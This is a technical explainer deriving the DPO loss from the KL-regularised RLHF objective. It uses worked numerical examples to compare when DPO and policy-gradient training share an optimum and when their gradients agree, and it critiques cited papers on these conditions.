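# Direct preference optimisation as maximum likelihood, and when its gradient raises expected reward

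## What DPO and policy-gradient training each optimise

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate network to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. The second stage normally uses a policy gradient, which is an estimate, made from the model's own responses, of how to change the model's parameters to raise the average score. DPO does not need the scoring network or responses sampled from the model during training. Whether it still changes the model in the same direction as a policy gradient would depends on what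 each method optimises.

### Reward, the reference policy and the regularised value

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and generates a response $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over possible actions. Here the actions are responses, so the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$.

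A reward is a number that measures how good a response is. The theory behind both methods assumes that a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, generates the judges' preferences. A policy's expected reward is the average reward of its responses, weighted by their probabilities.

Maximising expected reward alone is risky in practice. Developers have only an estimate of $r^*$, and they fitted it to the responses of some earlier model. A policy that wanders far from those responses can reach text on which the estimate is worthless, or can collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Rafailov and colleagues give these as the two reasons for a penalty on departures from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which it imitates good example responses. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler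 (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi_\theta$ puts probability on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely produces. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the regularised value is what remains after subtracting it, averaged over prompts:

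$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In this example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The reference policy assigns each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
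| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Always answering A earns the most reward, but J is highest when the probability of A is about 0.88. If $\beta$ is raised to 2, J is highest at about 0.62.

### The policy gradient

To climb J one needs its gradient with respect to $\theta$. The difficulty is that $\theta$ changes which responses appear, not how good each one is, and a sum over every possible response is far too long to compute. For a single prompt (leaving $x$ out of the notation), three lines get around this:

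$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r^*(y)] = \sum_y r^*(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r^*(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r^*(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(r^*(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - b\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

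The top line is the log-derivative trick. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the sum becomes an average over the policy's own responses, which we can estimate from a few samples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) starts its survey of the field from this identity, which yields REINFORCE.

The number $b$ in the middle line is a baseline, which may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. With $b$ near the average reward, updates raise the probability of sampled responses with above-average reward and lower the probability of those below average.

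The last line adds the KL term. Differentiating the penalty by the product rule gives two terms. One is $\beta$ times the same average as before, which is zero. The other is subtracted from each response's reward, in proportion to how much more probable the response is now than under the reference. At the peak in the two-response example, the reward after this deduction is 0.72 for both A and B. A baseline of 0.72 then makes every weight zero, so the policy stops changing.

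The formula creates two practical requirements. The average runs over responses from the current policy, so after every update the trainer has to draw new samples or correct for the old ones having come from an earlier policy. Each new sample also needs a reward, which a file of old comparisons cannot supply because no judge has seen the response. The reward has to come from a source that can score new text, such as a learned reward model or an automatic check of whether a mathematical answer is right. The popular algorithms differ mainly in how they handle the noise and the computation required. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and trains an extra network, the critic, to supply the baseline. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting memory and computation use among PPO's drawbacks. Group relative policy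 optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt.

### From preferences to rewards

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to put a number on either, so the raw data consist of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model connects them to rewards. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the reward gap between them, through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

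$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so the absolute level of reward for a prompt can't be inferred from comparisons. That level isn't needed, because a constant shift in reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged, as shown earlier for the baseline.

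Maximum likelihood, the standard way to infer gaps from preferences under this model, picks the gap that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Suppose 100 judges compare A with B and 73 choose A. The log-likelihood of a gap $\Delta$ is $73 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 27 \log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. It equals −69.3 at a gap of 0, −58.3 at a gap of 1 and −85.9 at a gap of 3, and it peaks at 0.99, where the predicted probability matches the observed 73 per cent. The likelihood is low at a gap of 3 because the 27 votes for B would be very improbable. Real datasets often have only one vote per pair, and the likelihood of a single vote keeps rising however large the gap in favour of the chosen option becomes. A sensible estimate therefore depends on many pairs sharing one set of parameters.

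### Two routes from the same data

RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, begins with the SFT model and goes on in these steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the SFT model and have judges mark the better one in each pair.
2. Fit a reward model by maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry. The network is often a copy of the SFT model with one added layer that outputs a single number.
3. Sample responses from the current policy, score them with the reward model, subtract the KL deduction and take a policy-gradient step.
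4. Repeat the third step, with new responses each time, until the score stops improving or the policy has moved too far.

DPO uses the same kind of data and a shorter procedure:

1. Sample pairs from the reference policy and have judges mark them, or take an existing dataset of marked pairs.
2. Compute the probability of both responses in a pair under the policy and under the reference policy.
3. Take a gradient step that makes the recorded preferences more likely under Bradley-Terry, with the implicit reward $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ standing where the reward model's score would stand.
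4. Repeat the second and third steps over the fixed dataset.

DPO fits the policy with the same likelihood that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. Training requires no text generation and no critic or reward model in memory. Because the reference policy's probabilities never change, Lambert recommends in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* computing them once in advance, which halves peak memory use. When a public dataset comes from a model that is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in reference policy to imitate the preferred responses.

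In recent model reports, DPO is mostly one training stage among several. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their reasoning model by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and observed gains at each stage. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used DPO in the same position, with 150,000 pairs. *Ministral 3* (2026) and the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describe online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy during training. For the Ministral reasoning models, it comes last, after GRPO. OpenAI also offers DPO in its fine-tuning service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used on gpt-4.1-mini. Reinforcement learning can also handle preferences, as in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which ends its reinforcement learning with a separate RLHF stage. These are mostly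 open models, and the developers of the leading closed models publish much less about their training.

### Three questions about agreement

Accounts of DPO differ on whether it does the same job as a policy gradient. Lambert writes that DPO uses gradient ascent to solve the same objective as RLHF. Shen and colleagues place DPO outside the policy-gradient family, on the ground that it replaces the expected-reward objective with another one. There is less conflict here than there seems to be, because "the same" can refer to any of three things:

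- whether the policy that maximises J is also the policy that minimises the DPO loss;
- whether, at the parameters the model has now, a DPO step points the same way as the gradient of J;
- whether a DPO run of realistic length, on a real dataset, ends with a policy that earns more reward than the one it started from.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO and policy-gradient training share an optimum. Their theorem is that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with Bradley-Terry equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. This describes the end of training but not the path to it, because the gradients of two functions with the same maximum can point in quite different directions elsewhere.

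A DPO step can lower expected reward even when the preference label is correct. In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The policy starts equal to the reference policy, with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Each response has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A DPO step on a single pair, with B correctly preferred to C, raises B's score and lowers C's by the same amount, say 0.1. The probabilities become roughly 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the expected reward drops from 1.45 to 1.44. Because C had little probability to lose, most of B's gain came from A, the best response. J also falls, because the KL penalty rises from zero.

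With $\beta = 1$, the policy that maximises J in this example gives A a probability of about 0.74 and B about 0.25. The step moved both probabilities away from these values, even though it improved the DPO loss on the pair. Lambert writes that on each batch DPO "takes gradient steps directly towards the optimal solution", but a shared optimum is not enough to justify that claim. Pairs that include A would move the policy in the other direction, so the direction of the average step depends on how often such pairs occur and how much weight they get.

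Even if each step points in a direction that raises expected reward, a whole run can fail because steps overshoot or fit noise in a small dataset, while a run with some bad steps can still end with a much better model. Liu and colleagues met a failure of this kind when they trained Instella-MoE, a model that divides its work among many sub-networks called experts. Their naive DPO run converged, but the resulting model scored lower on benchmarks than the SFT model it started from. The same recipe caused no such drop in a conventional model. They suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts, which they had set for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. Turning these off cut the share of tokens whose top-ranked expert differed from the SFT model's choice from 54 to 5 per cent, and DPO then improved response quality while preserving reasoning. Benchmark accuracy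 is not the true reward, and the fault probably lay in the routing rather than the preference gradient. Even so, the DPO loss had converged on a worse model, which they discovered only by evaluating the model's own answers.

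## Deriving the DPO loss and the conditions for a shared optimum

For any reward, the policy that maximises J has an exact formula. Solving it for the reward lets us write the difference in reward between two responses in terms of their probabilities. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. The derivation below follows Rafailov and colleagues and considers a single prompt, which the notation omits.

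### The policy that maximises J

With the KL penalty written inside the average,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r^*(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r^*(y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The second form only moves the reward inside the logarithm, using $r^* = \beta \log \exp(r^*/\beta)$. Its denominator is positive for every response, like a probability, but it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r^*(y)/\beta)$, turns it into a proper distribution:

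$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r^*(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J(\theta) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Z depends on the reward, the reference policy and β, but not on θ, so the first term of J is a constant. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore $\pi^*$ maximises J, and the maximum value of J is $\beta \log Z$.

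$\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. In the earlier example with two responses (rewards 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5, β = 0.5), the unnormalised weights are 3.69 and 0.50, so response A has a probability of 0.88. $\beta \log Z$ is 0.72, which is the peak value of J in that table.

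A policy gradient on J is thus a way of reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$ without computing $\pi^*$ directly, which would require Z, a sum over every possible response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the same identity to score policies by how far their J falls short of the maximum, which equals β times their KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

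### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r^*(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C (rewards 2, 1 and 0, reference probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, β = 1), the optimal policy has probabilities 0.744, 0.246 and 0.010. The first term on the right is 0.40 for A, −0.60 for B and −1.60 for C. Adding $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.60, recovers the true rewards.

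Z is the unknown quantity here, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Substituting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

Nothing in this equation is approximate. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that maximises J predicts their preferences exactly. DPO uses the equation in the opposite direction. It replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and searches for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the negative log-likelihood is

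$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO maximises the likelihood of the labels, which are the judge's choices between two given responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the example responses themselves. The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of the two responses only through their ratio, so it does not fix how large either one should be. The same cancellation works when judges rank more than two responses, and Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding loss.

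The implicit reward has a fixed level, unlike a reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one is the implicit reward of a policy, provided that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. That reward satisfies $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta) = 1$, which requires the policy's probabilities to sum to one. This is why B has an implicit reward of −0.60 at the optimum although its true reward is 1. A negative implicit reward means only that a response is less probable under the policy than under the reference.

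### Two distances from one target

With unlimited labels for a pair, a share $p^*$ of them favours $y_1$ and the rest favour $y_2$. If the policy predicts the share $p_\theta$, the average DPO loss on the pair is

$$-p^* \log p_\theta - (1 - p^*) \log (1 - p_\theta) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

Here $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the judges' choices, the part of the loss that comes from their disagreement. Training can't reduce it, so even a perfect policy has a DPO loss above zero. The KL divergence compares two distributions over two outcomes, and it is zero when the predicted preference is right.

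J and the DPO loss are therefore both distances from $\pi^*$, plus constants, but they weight errors differently. J compares whole distributions over responses, averaging over responses sampled from the policy, while the DPO loss compares preference probabilities, averaging over the pairs in the dataset. The table gives both quantities for four policies in the three-response example, assuming that the three possible pairs are equally common.

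| Probabilities of A, B and C | J | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.744, 0.246, 0.010 (the optimum π*) | 1.603 | 0.510 |
| 0.750, 0.249, 0.001 | 1.596 | 0.680 |
| 0.600, 0.390, 0.010 | 1.553 | 0.534 |
| 0.500, 0.450, 0.050 (the reference) | 1.450 | 0.693 |

The policy in the second row produces C ten times too rarely. This hardly affects J, because C should appear in only one response in a hundred. It raises the DPO loss much more, because C occurs in two of the three pairs and 27 per cent of judges prefer it to B, whereas this policy predicts 3 per cent. The policy in the third row gives too much probability to B and too little to A. Moving from the second row to the third would improve the DPO loss considerably, but it would lower J and reduce expected reward from 1.75 to 1.59. Both measures are still best in the first row.

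### When the optima coincide

The derivation gives DPO and policy-gradient training the same optimum under these conditions:

- Judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the same true reward that J averages. The scale of the reward matters here even though its level does not, because doubling every reward changes the predicted preferences.
- Both methods use the same β and the same reference policy, and the reference gives every response a positive probability.
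- Some setting of the model's parameters produces $\pi^*$.
- For each prompt, the compared pairs connect all the responses, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.
- The dataset has enough labels to reveal the true preference probabilities, and training fits them fully.

The fourth condition fails if the data for the three-response example contain only comparisons of B with C. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever B is about 24 times as probable as C, whatever the probability of A. A policy with that ratio that gives A, the best response, a probability of 0.01 fits the labels as well as $\pi^*$ does, but its J is 0.31, far below the reference policy's 1.45. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the fourth condition a connected comparison graph, and they need it to show that policies with matching pairwise ratios match as a whole.

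No dataset compares all the possible responses to a prompt. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and used all six pairs, so the comparisons connect only those four. Kang shows that with unlimited data, if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, every two responses the reference can produce will eventually be compared. A reward from his model class that reaches the lowest possible preference loss must then equal the true reward on all of them, up to a constant for each prompt. Under exact optimisation, he treats DPO as RLHF with a change of variables, so the two yield the same policies. With finite data, the fitted model has to generalise from the pairs in the dataset, so in practice it matters whether they cover the important responses.

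Labels are scarce too. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the shared optimum in terms of the proportion α of judges who prefer $y_w$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If α is 1, the optimal ratio is infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single vote as α = 1, since one vote is only a very rough estimate of the true proportion. But a flexible enough model trained on single votes for long enough will still fit each vote as if α were 1, so its final policy depends on when training stops.

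The number of comparisons needed depends on the goal, because learning which response is best is easier than learning all of $\pi^*$. According to Kang, earlier work bounds the shortfall in J by a quantity proportional to 1/n for n comparisons. Kang proves that the reward lost by picking the fitted reward's top-ranked response shrinks much faster, exponentially in n, assuming the best response beats all others by some minimum margin.

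In an experiment with film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure expected reward directly, along with KL divergence. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive continuations, making 22 training runs across several methods. As β varies, $\pi^*$ traces out the highest reward attainable at each level of KL divergence, so methods that reached their shared optimum would lie on a single curve. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly, so PPO must have stopped short of the optimum. DPO may not have reached it either, because the preferred review in each pair was always the one with the higher score, whereas Bradley-Terry judges would sometimes have chosen the other. The experiment is evidence that DPO optimises well on a small problem, but it doesn't test the theorem.

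### A disputed condition on the reference policy

Yang and colleagues argue that the shared optimum needs one more condition. Their argument uses the log-ratio of a pair, $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)$, which is positive when a policy gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. By the formula for $\pi^*$,

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

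If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response and the reward gap is too small to compensate, the policy that maximises J also favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens in the data, meaning that $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ exceeds the negative of the reward gap divided by β for every pair. On their conference poster, they shorten this to the claim that DPO equals RLHF only when the inequality holds.

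A single pair that violates the inequality can test the claim. Let β = 0.1, the reward gap be 0.5 and the reference log-ratio be −8, which is below the threshold of −5. The optimum of J then has a log-ratio of −8 + 0.5/0.1 = −3. For DPO, a reward gap of 0.5 means 62 per cent of judges choose the better response. The policy implies this share when $0.1 \times (\delta_\pi + 8) = 0.5$, which also gives $\delta_\pi = -3$. The table shows the DPO loss on both sides of that point, first with all the labels and then with only the labels that favour the better response.

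| Log-ratio of the policy | Predicted preference for the better response | Loss with all labels | Loss with favourable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −3 | 0.62 | 0.663 | 0.474 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.673 | 0.371 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.882 | 0.127 |

With all the labels, the loss is lowest at −3, where J has its maximum, so the two optima coincide even though the inequality is violated. Both policies still make the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the preferred one, down from nearly 3,000 times at the start.

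Yang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that the substitution into the Bradley-Terry model is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, but say they need their assumption for the objectives to be equivalent. They argue that the DPO loss always falls as the log-ratio rises, so DPO's optimum lies at infinity, while RLHF's is finite and may be negative. That describes the last column of the table, where no judge ever chooses the other response, but under the Bradley-Terry model some judges choose it whenever the reward gap is finite.

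Even if every label favoured the same response, the inequality would not separate the methods, because DPO's optimum would be infinite and RLHF's finite for a good reference policy too. The proof also fails to separate them. To show that $\pi^*$ is not optimal for DPO when the inequality fails, Yang and colleagues raise the log-ratio slightly and calculate the change in loss for one label order. The formula contains the reward gap, β and the size of the change, but not the reference log-ratio, so the same argument would apply to reference policies that satisfy the inequality. Elsewhere in the paper, they give DPO's optimal log-ratio as $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ plus the reward gap over β, the same as RLHF's.

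The inequality is instead the condition for the shared optimum to rank a pair as most judges do. Chen and colleagues had published an equivalent condition, in terms of α, in 2024. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one, and they show that it can be below 100 per cent even for a perfectly trained policy. In the example above, lowering β to 0.05 would produce the human ranking, since the optimal log-ratio becomes −8 + 10 = 2, but it would also weaken the penalty on leaving the reference policy. Reward accuracy, a common DPO training metric, can hide the distinction because it measures only whether the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The example pair passes that check even at a log-ratio of −3.

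Estimates of how often the shared optimum misranks pairs in practice differ widely. Chen and colleagues calculated the best achievable ranking accuracy for four preference-tuned models on a dataset that records the proportion of judges who preferred each response. The median over a range of β values was between 93 and 99 per cent, while the models themselves achieved 40 to 42 per cent. On those figures, most of the misranking comes from training that stops far from the optimum. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 per cent of pairs violate their inequality when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the reference and β = 0.1.

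The assumed reward gaps probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues give the average gap divided by β as 0.20, which implies an average gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would then agree with the label only 50.5 per cent of the time. Either the labels are nearly random, or the scores are not on the scale that the inequality requires. A gap of 1 would move the threshold to −10, which is still small compared with the reference log-ratios' standard deviation of 47. This spread may reflect length as much as quality, since each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Chen and colleagues caution that length can reduce ranking accuracy for this reason.

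Yang and colleagues' remedy is constrained preference optimisation (CPO). They add to J a bonus, with weight γ, for a high average log-ratio on the preference pairs. From this they derive a loss that subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l) - m\big)\right], \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

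The margin makes the policy open a wider gap than the labels alone would justify, especially between responses that the reference rarely produces. CPO therefore has a different optimum from J, one that ranks the recorded pairs more reliably. Taken literally, the formula is hard to apply to long text. For a 100-token response in which each token has probability 0.5, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{30}$. The published algorithm includes no rescaling, although the experiments use γ = 0.25.

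In the main comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO's gains over DPO were modest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 26.6 per cent, against 25.1 for DPO. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, CPO's win rate was 32.6 per cent, against 28.9 for DPO, with 90 per cent intervals of about two points either way. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20 to 40 per cent of the dataset. DPO's length-corrected win rate was then between 15 and 17 per cent, and CPO's between 24 and 28. A bad reference policy hurts DPO, as the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts, but it should also hurt RLHF with the same β and reference, and the comparison includes no such run.

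## Comparing the two gradients term by term

Writing both gradients as averages over pairs of responses helps show whether a DPO step agrees with a policy-gradient step before either method reaches its optimum. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives this form for both J and the DPO loss in a study of which responses developers should send to judges. The derivation below reaches the same formulas, again for a single prompt.

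### The gradient of J over pairs

The policy gradient of J weights each sampled response by its true reward, minus $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus a baseline. The middle term is the implicit reward $r_\theta$. The reference policy doesn't depend on θ, so $\nabla r_\theta = \beta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r^*(y) - r_\theta(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big].$$

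Now draw two responses independently from the policy, and use the value of $r^* - r_\theta$ for $y_2$ as the baseline for $y_1$. This is a legitimate baseline because it does not depend on $y_1$. The weight on $\nabla r_\theta(y_1)$ becomes the true gap minus the implicit gap:

$$\Delta^* = r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2), \qquad \Delta_\theta = r_\theta(y_1) - r_\theta(y_2).$$

Exchanging the roles of the two responses gives a second expression for the same gradient, and the average of the two is

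$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_2))\big].$$

The last bracket is the direction that raises the implicit reward of $y_1$ relative to that of $y_2$. Its weight is the true reward gap minus the implicit reward gap. At $\pi^*$ the two gaps are equal for every pair, so every term is zero.

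The gradient of expected reward can be written exactly as an average over pairs of responses. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) derived this form in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* by using the policy's average reward as the baseline. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on allocating samples in reinforcement learning, includes a version for a finite group of responses. If a trainer samples several responses and subtracts from each reward the average of the others, the gradient estimate is exactly half the average, over all pairs in the group, of the reward gap times the difference in log-probability gradients. Algorithms that compare responses within a group, such as GRPO, therefore already learn from pairs, apart from any rescaling of the rewards.

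### The DPO direction over pairs

For one labelled pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give for the DPO loss leads to a descent direction of

$$\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_l) - r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

The weight in front is the probability that the policy assigns to the opposite label. It is 0.5 for every pair when training starts at the reference policy, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes confident in the recorded label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

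The true reward appears nowhere in that expression. It enters through the frequency of each label. Keep the two responses in a fixed order, $y_1$ and $y_2$. With probability $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ the judge prefers $y_1$, and the coefficient on $\nabla r_\theta(y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(y_2)$ is $1 - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. Otherwise the judge prefers $y_2$, and the coefficient is $-\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. The average coefficient is

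$$\sigma(\Delta^*)\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)) - (1 - \sigma(\Delta^*))\,\sigma(\Delta_\theta) = \sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta).$$

If μ is the distribution from which the pairs came, the DPO direction is therefore

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(y_1, y_2) \sim \mu}\big[(\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta))\,(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_2))\big].$$

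This is an average over many labels, and individual steps can differ considerably from it. With a true gap of 1 and an implicit gap of 0, 73 per cent of labels give a coefficient of 0.5 and the rest give −0.5, so the average is 0.23.

The DPO coefficient subtracts $\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ because DPO maximises the logarithm of the preference probability, and it reaches zero when the predicted probability is correct. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, instead treat the preference probability itself as a reward and maximise its average over fixed pairs. A calculation like the one above gives their objective a coefficient proportional to $2\sigma(\Delta^*) - 1$, which stays positive for a better response however far the policy has moved. They add separate terms to keep the policy near its earlier training data.

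In online DPO, the pairs come from the current policy, so changing θ also changes which pairs appear. The full derivative of the average loss would include a term for this, which would push the policy towards producing pairs that are easy for it to classify, whether or not the responses are good. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual practice, which omits this term by keeping the sampled pairs fixed during each update. The formula for the DPO direction then applies with μ set to two independent draws from the policy.

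### Expected reward and J

The gradient of expected reward alone has the true gap $\Delta^*$ as its coefficient, while the gradient of J, which includes the KL penalty, has $\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta$. The two gradients are equal at the reference policy, because every implicit reward is zero there and so $\Delta_\theta = 0$. The same result follows from the KL divergence, which has its minimum at the reference policy and therefore zero gradient there.

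Elsewhere, the gradients of expected reward and J are equal only if the gradient of the KL divergence is zero. For a model that can adjust the probability of every response separately, this happens only at the reference policy. A more restricted model may be unable to reproduce the reference policy, and the KL gradient is then zero at the closest policy the model can reach.

Once training is under way, a step can rightly lower expected reward, because J also penalises distance from the reference policy. In the earlier example with two responses (rewards 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5, β = 0.5), suppose that the policy has overshot the optimum of 0.88 and now gives A a probability of 0.95. The implicit gap is 1.47, larger than the true gap of 1. The coefficient in the gradient of J is −0.47 and the DPO coefficient is −0.08, so both methods move the policy back towards the reference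 by lowering the probability of A. Expected reward falls because A is the better response. The cleanest test of whether DPO raises expected reward is therefore its first step from the reference policy, where the penalty cannot explain a fall.

### How the logistic function weights the pairs

The logistic function is increasing, so $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ has the same sign as $\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta$. For any single pair, the average DPO update and the corresponding term in the gradient of J therefore point the same way. Their directions can differ only when the terms are summed over pairs, because the two methods give the pairs different relative weights.

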